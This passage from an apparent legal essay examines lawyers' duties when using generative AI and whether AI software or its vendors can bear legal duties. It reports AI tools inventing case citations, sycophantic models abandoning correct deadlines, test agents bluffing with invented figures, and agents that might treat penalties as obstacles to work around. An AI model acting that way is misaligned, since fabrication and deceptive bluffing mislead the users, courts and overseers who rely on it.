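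The committee was stricter about court papers. Before filing, lawyers must review the tool's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority. They also can't leave it to AI alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim.

The committee did not require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI. A lawyer must answer if the client asks, and must raise the subject unprompted if the output will influence a significant decision, such as when the lawyer uses AI to predict a trial's outcome. Confidentiality rules are stricter, and the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Perlman, in *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), goes further, advising lawyers to consult the client, for now, before using AI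 for anything beyond autocompleting simple text. Perlman was chief reporter of the commission behind the technology comment to Rule 1.1.

A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for time spent. If entering the tenant's facts into an AI tool takes 15 minutes and checking the draft takes an hour, the lawyer can bill 75 minutes, even if writing the draft without AI would have taken four hours. A lawyer who charges a flat fee may have to lower it when AI does much of the work, because the old fee could become unreasonable. Lawyers generally can't bill one client for learning to use a tool that they will use for all their clients.

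These fee rules also affect who pays for checking the AI's work. A client billed by the hour pays for that time, so the lawyer has little financial reason to skimp on it. Under a flat fee, the lawyer gets no extra pay for checking, so has a financial reason to do less of it.

### Supervising people and software

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 deal with work that a lawyer hands to others. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to set up measures so that its lawyers follow the professional rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make similar efforts to see that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 sets parallel duties for the oversight of nonlawyers such as paralegals and investigators. Under both rules, a lawyer who orders or knowingly approves someone else's misconduct is responsible for it. So is a manager or direct supervisor who learns of the misconduct in time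 to limit the damage but does nothing. Opinion 512 applies these duties to AI by advising managers to set clear policies on its use and supervisors to make sure that staff are trained and follow the policies.

In 2012, on the recommendation of Perlman's commission, the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3, which covers nonlawyers. According to Perlman, the change signaled that lawyers increasingly use help that isn't human. New comments covered services from outside the firm, including online storage of client files. A lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that such a service is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations, and the effort required depends partly on the provider's "education, experience and reputation". For an AI tool, Perlman suggests looking into how its developer trained it, what procedures guard against errors and what studies have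 found about its reliability. Autocomplete needs no special oversight, but a lawyer should review an AI-written memo as carefully as one written by a summer associate.

The rule doesn't fit software perfectly. Its main text still refers to a nonlawyer and to "the person's conduct". The argument for applying it to AI therefore relies on the title and the comments, and comments do not add duties. This makes little difference in practice, because a lawyer who files a tool's mistaken output without reading it has also breached Rule 1.1.

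Rule 5.3 makes the lawyer responsible for the software's work without giving the software any duty of its own. A junior lawyer, by contrast, has a licence and also owes the client competent work. If an associate writes a bad brief under a partner's supervision, the client can complain about both of them, but if AI writes it, she can complain only about the partner.

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, drew a similar distinction in a 2023 order requiring lawyers to file a certificate about AI. He wrote that lawyers swear an oath, whereas AI systems "hold no allegiance to any client". Perlman objects that the same reasoning would apply to summer associates, who also make mistakes, yet courts require no certificate about them. That is a good argument against the certificate, but it is no reason to think that the software owes anyone a duty. Under Perlman's approach, the whole duty stays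 with the supervising lawyer.

### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts began serious enforcement with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) explained why the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had fined Heather Hersh $2,500. Hersh was appealing a sanction against a colleague at her firm for suing without properly investigating the client's claims. Her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, including a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a sanction when it had affirmed one.

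When the court asked her to explain, Hersh blamed publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only after they asked directly, and they did not believe her claim that it had merely helped her organize her arguments. They concluded that she had not verified the brief and had been evasive about it. Elrod accepted that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully, but wrote that ignorance of its risks, if it was ever an excuse, "is certainly no longer so".

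The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerned supervision more directly. The lawyer the court had appointed for John Farris's criminal appeal drafted the brief with CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product built for legal work. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, he had only recently adopted it and did not check its output well enough. The brief misquoted two real cases and misstated what they held. The judges considered his conduct under Rule 5.3, removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The think tank AEI quotes their reasoning that duties of competence and candor "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

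Three weeks earlier, the same court had imposed heavier fines in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. It ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees on appeal and double costs. According to LawSites (2026), the court did not expressly find that AI was the cause. The judges thought the cause made no difference, because a lawyer should personally read and verify every citation in a filing.

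Courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. A magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

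These sanctions mainly protect the courts. Hersh paid the court, and the lawyers in *Whiting* had to pay the court and their opponents, so none of the money went to their own clients. A sanction can even harm the client, because a judge may respond to false citations by ending the case in the opponent's favor. A federal judge in New York did this before ordering the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

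A client who wants compensation still has to sue for malpractice and prove a loss, but the award can be much larger than a court's fine. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, for misconduct in several matters. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal court asked her for copies of four cases she had cited. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and she admitted only under questioning that she had used AI and couldn't find the cases. The court fined her $7,500. Two clients she had represented in a dispute over a roof won $625,000 from her for malpractice.

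### The growing count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026). Williams gives a higher count of more than 2,293.

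Only some of these cases involve lawyers' errors. In February 2026 Elrod counted 239 involving American lawyers, leaving out errors by judges and people representing themselves. The database omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about.

Many more people now use AI, so the increase does not show that lawyers have become more careless. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for. Charlotin's database is better evidence that lawyers still need to check the output of specialized products, since it includes cases involving CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé.

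### New York's Part 161

On March 25, 2026, New York's court system adopted a rule on AI in court papers, 22 NYCRR Part 161, which took effect on June 1. It permits lawyers and parties to use AI and does not require them to disclose it. It includes a model rule that requires them to understand the tool's limits, "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

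Williams, who works for one of the state's appeals courts, explains that each judge may choose whether to adopt the model rule. LexBlog (2026) instead presents these checks as a statewide requirement. The choice has little effect on what lawyers must do, because an older New York rule already treats a signature on a court paper as certifying that the paper contains no frivolous legal argument or false statement of fact. According to Mondaq, the advisory committee that proposed Part 161 said it was not creating a new duty.

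The Fifth Circuit, where Elrod sits, considered requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments called the rule unnecessary, and the court posted a reminder on its website instead. Perlman opposes mandatory disclosure because ordinary word processors now include generative AI. Microsoft Word, for example, repeatedly suggested endings for his sentences as he wrote.

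### Whether lawyers can check everything

Judges expect lawyers who use AI in court to check all of its output. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers do so because skipping the check risks sanctions, malpractice suits and damage to their reputations, which are worse than the work of checking. Charlotin's database is evidence against this, at least for lawyers who don't expect to be wrong. A penalty cannot deter someone who doesn't see the risk, and Restrepo and colleagues report that many of the first lawyers sanctioned said they had mistaken the tool for a curated database like Westlaw.

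Knowing that AI can invent citations doesn't always stop lawyers from filing them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification, but one of its lawyers filed invented citations anyway. The other side had also filed invented citations. In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from appearing in that federal district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

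People tend to watch a machine less closely the longer it runs without a fault, a problem that researchers first studied in cockpits and control rooms. A more accurate tool may therefore prevent fewer bad filings than one would expect. In an invented example, a tool gets one citation in 20 wrong, and a wary lawyer catches nine out of ten errors. About 18% of briefs with 40 citations would still contain an error (1 − 0.995^40). If the tool improves tenfold, to one error in 200, but the lawyer relaxes and catches only half of the errors, the share of bad briefs falls only to about 10% (1 − 0.9975^40).

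*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that law students who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who never had. Those experiences may have made students more careful, or careful students may simply notice more fabrications. The same study tested three chatbots on Indian contract law, and Meta AI's stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10 despite frequent errors. A lawyer therefore can't safely check only the answers that a tool marks as doubtful.

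Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more efficiency AI offers lawyers, the more they need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. He calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025). *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that he has no new evidence and that lawyers use AI for some of the work on a file, not all of it.

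The time saved varies by task. AI saves time only if instructing it and checking the result take less time than doing the work without it.

| Task for the AI | How the lawyer checks the result | How much time it still saves |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening the lawyer's own prose | Rereads it | Most |
| Summarizing 2,000 contracts | Compares a random sample with the originals | Most, with some risk of error |
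| Finding cases for a known argument | Reads each case and confirms that it is still good law | Some, if finding the cases was the slow part |
| Making sure no defense or controlling case is missing | Researches the question again | Little or none |

Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for the last task. The randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues is evidence against a broader version, since law students worked considerably faster with AI on most tasks. But some of their work contained hallucinations, so they had not spent all the time that full checking would take.

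In one field, lawyers already accept less than full checking. In large lawsuits, software sorts documents by whether the other side is entitled to them, and courts have allowed this for more than a decade. Lawyers can label a sample by hand and measure what share of the relevant documents the software found. Williams explains that this method doesn't work for drafting because the documents form a fixed set and each has a reasonably clear right answer, whereas every brief is a new piece of writing that a single invented case can ruin. Courts therefore seem right to demand that lawyers check every citation in a brief, even where this cancels out the savings from using AI.

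### Whether competence will require AI

Opinion 512 acknowledged that AI might become so common that competent lawyers would have to use it. Perlman expects this to happen, though in 2024 he thought it was almost certainly not coming soon. He thinks people will one day see a lawyer who starts drafting on a blank screen as they now see one who uses a typewriter. Email went through a similar change. Early ethics opinions suggested that lawyers might breach confidentiality by using it, but some states now require lawyers to have an email address to keep their licences.

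The tools are far stronger now, and more lawyers and judges use them. In a recent survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% used AI for legal research. In the October 2025 Vals comparison, AI products outscored lawyers on research questions. A lawyer who refuses even to try AI can no longer assume that refusing is the cautious choice.

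But Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to do what the matter reasonably needs, and a lawyer who finds the right law without AI has done that. New York's court system tells its judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing. A disciplinary authority there could hardly punish a lawyer for following the same advice.

Some lawyers also have reasons for caution that better models won't entirely remove. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that when New Jersey's public defenders explored using generative AI, they found hallucinations, incomplete output and trouble with nuanced legal contexts. Current models may do better on all three, but defenders also worry that details they send to a commercial provider could lose privilege.

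A narrower duty, to use AI as a second check on finished work, would be easier to justify. A lawyer who has written the tenant's answer could run it through a citation checker and ask a model which defenses are missing. This might reveal an omission that the lawyer would never catch by rereading the draft. The lawyer would look into each suggestion before acting on it, so a false alarm would take a few minutes to dismiss. Even the imperfect systems tested in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu et al., 2026) reliably flagged citations to cases that didn't exist. As such checkers become cheap and routine, a lawyer who files an invented case without running one will struggle to claim they were reasonably thorough.

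### People without a lawyer

Opinion 512 and the supervision rules protect the tenant only if she has a lawyer. If she asks a chatbot directly, no professional has to understand the tool, check its answer or tell her how it came to be used in her case. But the courts' rules still apply to her. A New York judge who adopts the model rule in Part 161 expects self-represented litigants, like lawyers, to know their tool's limits and verify what they file. Judges often only warn such litigants, but Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which one had to pay the other side's costs from fabricated citations.

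A lawyer can use legal training and experience to supervise an AI tool. The tenant turned to the chatbot because she had neither, and if it invents a defense, she will be the one signing an answer that contains it.

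## Whether the software itself can be bound by a duty

If a chatbot invents a defense and the tenant signs an answer containing it, she may feel that the chatbot has let her down. A lawyer who did the same would have breached a duty to her. The usual argument that the chatbot has breached none is short:

1. Only legal persons bear legal duties.
2. No AI system is a legal person.
3. So no AI system can owe anyone competence or diligence.

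This is hard to fault as a description of American law in 2026. Even O'Keefe (2025), who wants to change the law, concedes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling AI systems to obey the law is currently like telling cows or rocks to obey it. But the word "can" makes the conclusion too strong, because the premises show only that no AI system owes these duties now and leave open whether one could.

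### Agency law and the state bans

A lawyer acts as the client's agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, with the consent of both. Software does not meet this definition because it is not a person, and a comment in the same Restatement adds that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the comment and reports an apparent consensus among scholars that it is right, though a few would treat AI systems as "constructive agents". The comment dates from 2006, so its drafters were not thinking of programs that could draft a complaint and negotiate a settlement, but their reason, that a program is an instrument of the person using it, still applies.

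Four states have also passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute, which *Idaho Legislation* prints in full, forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), and Utah's followed in 2024. Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

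Oklahoma nearly became the fifth, but its ban stalled in the Senate after passing the House 94 to 2, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law, and the challenge was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

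These laws changed little when they passed, because AI systems had no rights or duties to lose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood later. One motive was to protect people like the tenant, and Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the bans, replies that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that ruling out AI liability does not make a company's liability any clearer. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a vendor would be better off than it is today if it could name a chatbot with no assets as the sole wrongdoer.

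The bans may also be narrower than they appear. In Tennessee, a statute that puts a duty on any "person" does not cover software, but the legislature could write one that names AI systems. Idaho's statute does not define personhood. If it means the capacity for both rights and duties, as the essay on the bans defines it, a court would have to decide whether having duties alone amounts to personhood.

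### Companies, ships and a chimpanzee

A legal person doesn't have to be able to think. Companies are legal persons and owe duties, though they have no minds. Software therefore can't be excluded merely because it lacks a mind, but the example of companies is consistent with the premise that only legal persons bear duties.

Nonhuman legal persons do seem to need people to act for them. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that they have worked through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples include Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Each had someone a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement by acting in the world without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human who answers for them.

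Ships are closer to a counterexample. In admiralty law, a person injured by a ship can often sue the ship itself, have a court seize it, and collect from the proceeds of its sale. In 1844 the US Supreme Court called the brig *Malek Adhel* the offender and upheld its forfeiture after its captain attacked other vessels, even though the owners were innocent.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) takes the usual modern view that suits against things are about people's rights in them. Such a suit is useful when the owner is abroad or unknown. On this view, a suit against a ship such as the *Malek Adhel* doesn't imply that the ship itself should have acted differently. A ship can be sold to cover a loss without having had a duty to prevent it, so suits against ships are a better model for a remedy than for a duty.

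In 2014, a New York court declined to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person in *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery*, partly because chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties". The standard argument about software goes in the opposite direction, holding that software has no duties because it isn't a person. Relying on both arguments is circular. Lawrence Solum avoided this circularity in 1992 by treating personhood as a label. On his account, to ask whether something should be a legal person is to ask which rights and duties it can and should have. The premise that only persons bear duties is then close to being true by definition, so it can't settle whether anyone should impose duties on software.

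### Conferring personhood

No AI system is a legal person, but a legislature could change that. Even a state that has banned AI personhood by statute can repeal the ban. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River in November 2024. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", although nothing came of it.

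There may be a way around the bans. According to *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), several states' laws already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company, a common form of small business, without continuous human oversight. Such a company would be a legal person that could hold money and buy insurance, and the tenant could sue it for negligence if it advised her badly.

Legal personhood alone would not let a client hold software to Rule 1.1, which requires lawyers to represent clients competently. A supermarket chain is a legal person, but it owes nobody competent legal representation because it has no law licence and has taken on no clients. To owe a lawyer's duties, software would need both legal personhood and either a state licence or a law that imposed those duties without one.

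### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* argues that an entity can have legal duties without being a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, whether or not it had any rights. They argue that the law already recognizes rights without duties, since it protects infants and people in comas but imposes no duties on them.

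O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the precedent for duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. They suggest that no class of beings has had duties without rights since abolition because every natural being able to respond to legal reasons is human, and so deserves rights as well. They also wonder whether society could keep withholding rights from AI agents once those agents mattered economically.

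They answer the objection that AI is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. When someone commits a stabbing, we blame the person and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The example is less helpful than it looks, because a safety regulator would put that requirement on the manufacturer and would have no need to address the knife.

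O'Keefe and colleagues agree that developers should have to make their agents follow the law. O'Keefe's separate essay best explains what a duty on the agent itself would add. Some scholars want vendors to be liable for AI agents as employers are for employees, but an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and software with no duties can't commit one. A court could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, which O'Keefe calls the fictive approach. He expects that comparison to become harder to make as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once.

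The comparison is hard to apply to legal advice because it depends on which human the court has in mind. A person with no law licence who told the tenant how to answer her landlord might be engaging in the unauthorized practice of law. If the chatbot has to behave as that person should, its duty may be to give her no advice. A lawyer would have to give her competent advice, but comparing the chatbot to a lawyer assumes a status that the software lacks. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with high-stakes uses such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and were not trying to solve this problem.

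### Objections to Law-Following AI

The fear behind the state bans applies here too, because a duty on the agent might let the vendor escape liability. O'Keefe and colleagues deny that it would, and Waltermann, in an article on AI and legal responsibility, lists this fear as one of three common misconceptions. They are right that two parties can owe the same duty, as an associate and a supervising partner both owe the client competent work. Whether the vendor could escape liability would depend on how a legislature drafted the law. If the law made the vendor automatically liable for every breach by its agent, the vendor would be worse off than under a rule that required the tenant to prove the vendor had been careless.

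O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents designed to follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects on technical grounds that modern models learn their behavior in training, and nobody can reduce that behavior to fixed rules. A developer therefore can't write code that makes a bad filing impossible. This is a good reason to doubt promises of reliable obedience, but a weaker objection to the duty itself, because the law binds lawyers even though nobody can guarantee their obedience.

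*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem that some actions that are harmless when one person takes them become harmful when an AI system takes them at scale. A lawyer who advises a tenant to demand a jury trial is doing ordinary work, but an AI agent that gave the same advice to 50,000 tenants in a week might bring a housing court to a halt. Rule 1.1 does not address that kind of harm.

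Desai (2026) uses agency law to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, but looks to software engineering rather than human rules for solutions. He argues that the ordinary division of work between a user's device and a central server already deals with several of the problems, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. For the tenant, the equivalent might be a program that can't display a filing deadline until it has retrieved the current statute. Such a control could protect her better than any duty, but it would not give her anyone to sue if it failed.

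### Knowing about a duty

Some people would argue that software cannot be given duties, even by statute, because a duty binds only something that can know about the duty and act because of it. In their view, a law declaring that hailstorms owe farmers a duty of care would not bind any hailstorm.

The law requires less of people than this argument implies. Albert Holland's lawyer, Bradley Collins, was wrong about when the federal filing period began, but he was still bound by his duties. A lawyer doesn't need a good motive either, since one who files on time only from fear of suspension has done what Rule 1.3 requires. Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what courts may do to him, and the law binds that man as much as anyone.

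The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought a legal system needs people who take an "internal point of view", which means they accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises the possibility of designing AI systems to do this. Nobody knows whether a language model can accept a standard in Hart's sense. But many people owe duties they don't accept, so accepting a duty can't be a condition of owing it.

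The law does seem to require some ability to find out what a duty entails and to adjust to it. A hailstorm and an electronic calendar have no such ability, but a language model has some. A model given a statute with a five-day deadline will plan the tenant's week around that deadline, and will change the plan if the statute is changed to allow ten days. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that existing systems reason about law and comply with rules well enough to meet the basic requirements for a legal actor.

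Sycophancy is a problem for this argument. A model that gives up the correct deadline because the tenant sounds doubtful is responding to her and not to the law. Occasional lapses would not defeat the argument, since lawyers sometimes give way to clients too, but frequent ones would suggest that the model has little capacity to respond to the law.

Someone who thinks that knowing about a duty requires consciousness won't accept any such test. The precedent of companies doesn't fully answer this objection, because a company contains people who can read and understand the rule, and software running alone doesn't. But the objection is only to saying that software is bound in the way a person is. A legislature could still set a standard for the software's work and hold someone responsible for it.

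### Fifty obstacle courses

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never depended on a person's inner thoughts. Their main example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court enforced a written agreement to sell a farm although the seller said he had been joking. The court looked at how the seller's words and conduct would appear to a reasonable person. If intent works this way, they argue, courts can find it in an AI agent's behavior without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

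They then tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts would take as signs of purpose in a person. In the first experiment, an agent had to build a small server program with a login system in a test environment rigged with missing components, permission errors, conflicts with other programs and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, with the order and severity of the failures randomized, the agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to a different programming language. It sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. Oddly, it finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs couldn't work and it had to start over.

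In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, including on some terms that nobody had suggested to them. They also bluffed by inventing budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

The results are interesting but limited. An agent that changed its goal in 6% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of keeping it through all 50 (0.94^50), and building one kind of server is a narrow test of purpose. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs Norm Ai, which is building what *The legal infrastructure for AI agents* (Nay, 2026) calls "the legal infrastructure" for an economy run largely by such agents.

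Persistence is also different from desire. Water flows around a fallen tree and continues downhill without wanting to reach the sea. An AI agent's persistence is far more flexible, and it is useful to say that "it was trying to build the server." But someone gave the agent that goal, and its persistence doesn't show that it cared about the outcome. Gervais and Nay concede that their experiment does not establish that the system "desired" anything. In an essay on regulating AI as risky agents without intentions, Ian Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do.

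Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) define intentionality as a pattern of behavior that includes purpose, foresight and coherence, and argue that it depends on design choices such as how much a system remembers and how far ahead it plans. If a vendor can increase or reduce the outward signs of intention by changing a memory setting, those signs are evidence about the vendor's choices as much as about the software.

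Gervais and Nay would probably agree, because they do not want software to bear duties. They call personhood "a blunt instrument" and want courts to attribute an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it. They compare this with the law on animals, which makes owners liable for some of the harm their animals do without needing a theory of the animals' intent. Even if courts accept their theory, then, their experiments are not evidence that the tenant's chatbot owes her any duty.

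### Reasonable conduct without intention

Most of the dispute about intention does not matter for competence and diligence, because courts and disciplinary authorities mainly judge the work. A lawyer who intended to file a tenant's answer by the Friday deadline but filed it on Monday has still failed the tenant.

Ayres and Balkin draw the same lesson for AI generally. Where liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by using software that has no intentions, so they would apply objective standards instead. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, they add that people shouldn't get a "reduced duty of care" by substituting an AI agent for a human one. A court could apply an objective standard to the chatbot's advice without deciding what the chatbot intended.

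Parts of these duties do depend on mental states. What counts as reasonable depends on what the adviser knew, so a court would need a way to decide what software knows. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a workable rule that an AI system knows whatever someone has typed into it during the task. If the tenant mentioned that the court papers arrived on Monday, the software knew the date of service. Some versions of Rule 1.3, such as California's, also refer to the lawyer's state of mind, but California's covers repeated failures too, which a reviewer could count. Loyalty is harder to apply to software because it means putting the client's interests before one's own, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot has any interests, though its vendor clearly does.

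Software can be judged by the standards of Rules 1.1 and 1.3 even though it has no intentions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. But complying with a standard does not mean owing a duty, since even an electronic calendar can comply with one.

### No licence, no money, no insurance

A lawyer who fails the tenant can lose money and their licence, but the chatbot has neither to lose. Gervais and Nay see this as a reason against granting AI systems personhood, arguing that nobody can fine an AI system, sanction it or collect compensation from it "in any meaningful sense".

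That alone doesn't prove that software can have no duties. A bankrupt, uninsured lawyer who retires tomorrow still owes the tenant competent work today. O'Keefe observes that people can sensibly call a king's act unlawful even if he is immune from prosecution. But enforcement fails in those cases because of something particular to the person, whereas with software it fails every time. The tenant could reasonably wonder what she gains from a duty that nobody could ever enforce.

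Legislatures could create substitutes for the remedies against lawyers. The table compares them.

| Remedy against a lawyer | Substitute for software | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Damages from the lawyer's own assets | A fund held in the software's name | Whoever pays into the fund |
| Payment by the lawyer's insurer | Compulsory insurance for each tool | The vendor, and users through higher prices |
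| Suspension until the lawyer is fit to practice | An order to stop and retrain the model | The vendor |
| Disbarment | Permanent withdrawal of the model | The vendor, and users who lose the service |

Insurance would help the tenant most. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or pooled compensation funds for systems whose errors are hard to trace to anyone's negligence. The cost need not be large. Suppose a tool answers a million questions about deadlines in a year, one answer in 10,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $5,000. The losses come to $500,000, or 50 cents a question. If the premium rose with the tool's error rate, the incentive to improve the tool would fall on the vendor, who pays the premium, and not on the software.

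A more ambitious proposal is to give software its own money. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that courts can take something from them. An agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, and might behave well to keep those resources. AI Frontiers presents this as a possibility that needs study, and says today's language models probably shouldn't receive personhood.

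A chatbot that answers the tenant's question and stops has no continuing project that a fine could interrupt. For agents that do have one, the experiments in *The Phantom Agent* give some reason for caution, since an agent that works around every obstacle may treat a penalty as another obstacle. Kolt (2026) also warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Somebody would also have to supply the fund's initial money, and a vendor could put in very little, just as the owner of a risky business can set up a company with almost no assets.

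Withdrawing a model looks like disbarment, and a Tennessee bill shows how it might work. The original version of SB 1493 (Tennessee General Assembly, 2026) would have let a court require an AI system to be retrained and stop it from operating until someone had corrected the violation. The order would have gone to "the defendant", meaning the people or company responsible for the AI. Lawmakers later replaced this plan, and the version that became law in May calls for a report by January 31, 2027, according to FastDemocracy.

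A vendor can retrain a model and test whether the error has gone, whereas a disciplinary authority that sends a careless lawyer on a course can't be sure it will work. But withdrawing a model, unlike disbarring one lawyer, takes the tool away from everyone who uses it, including people halfway through a case. Withdrawal is also easy to evade, because the vendor could release a slightly different model under another name, and a court would have to decide whether it was the same one.

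In each row of the table, someone other than the software bears the cost. A defender of duties for software could reasonably reply that the same is true of companies, since a fine on a company ultimately costs its shareholders. But a company has assets separate from its shareholders' and directors who can read the judgment and change how the business works. A legislature could give software a fund and someone to manage it, but that would more or less create a new company, and the legislature could just as well put the duty on the company that already exists.

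Holding the vendor responsible works only if there is a vendor. If a tenant downloads a free model and runs it on her own laptop for legal help, no vendor is providing her with a service, the developer may not know she exists, and nobody can recall her copy. A duty on the software would fill this gap, but she couldn't collect compensation for a breach unless someone had already paid into a fund.

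## Whether the company behind a tool can be held to a lawyer's duties

The company that offers a chatbot to tenants is a legal person, unlike the software. It can sign contracts, buy insurance and pay damages, so it could bear a duty to do competent and diligent legal work for its users. Rules 1.1 and 1.3 do not impose that duty on it, largely because the law bars most companies from doing legal work for the public.

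### Why the Rules apply only to lawyers

The rules on competence and diligence both begin "A lawyer shall", so if a tenant complained to a disciplinary authority that a chatbot had given her the wrong deadline, the authority could not use either rule against the chatbot's vendor. The vendor couldn't bring itself under the rules by applying for an ordinary law licence, because states give those to individuals who have met requirements such as passing a bar exam.

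Rule 5.5, which also binds only lawyers, bars them from practicing where they aren't licensed and from helping anyone else practice without a license. State laws against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) apply to everyone else, and each state has its own definition of legal practice, often a vague one. Most definitions cover representing other people in court, drafting legal documents for them and advising them on how the law applies to their situation. People may do all of this for themselves, and anyone may publish general information about the law.

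States have not always been so strict about who may practice law. Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois, however, already required a licence. In 1841 its Supreme Court refused a court paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and described the requirement as protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

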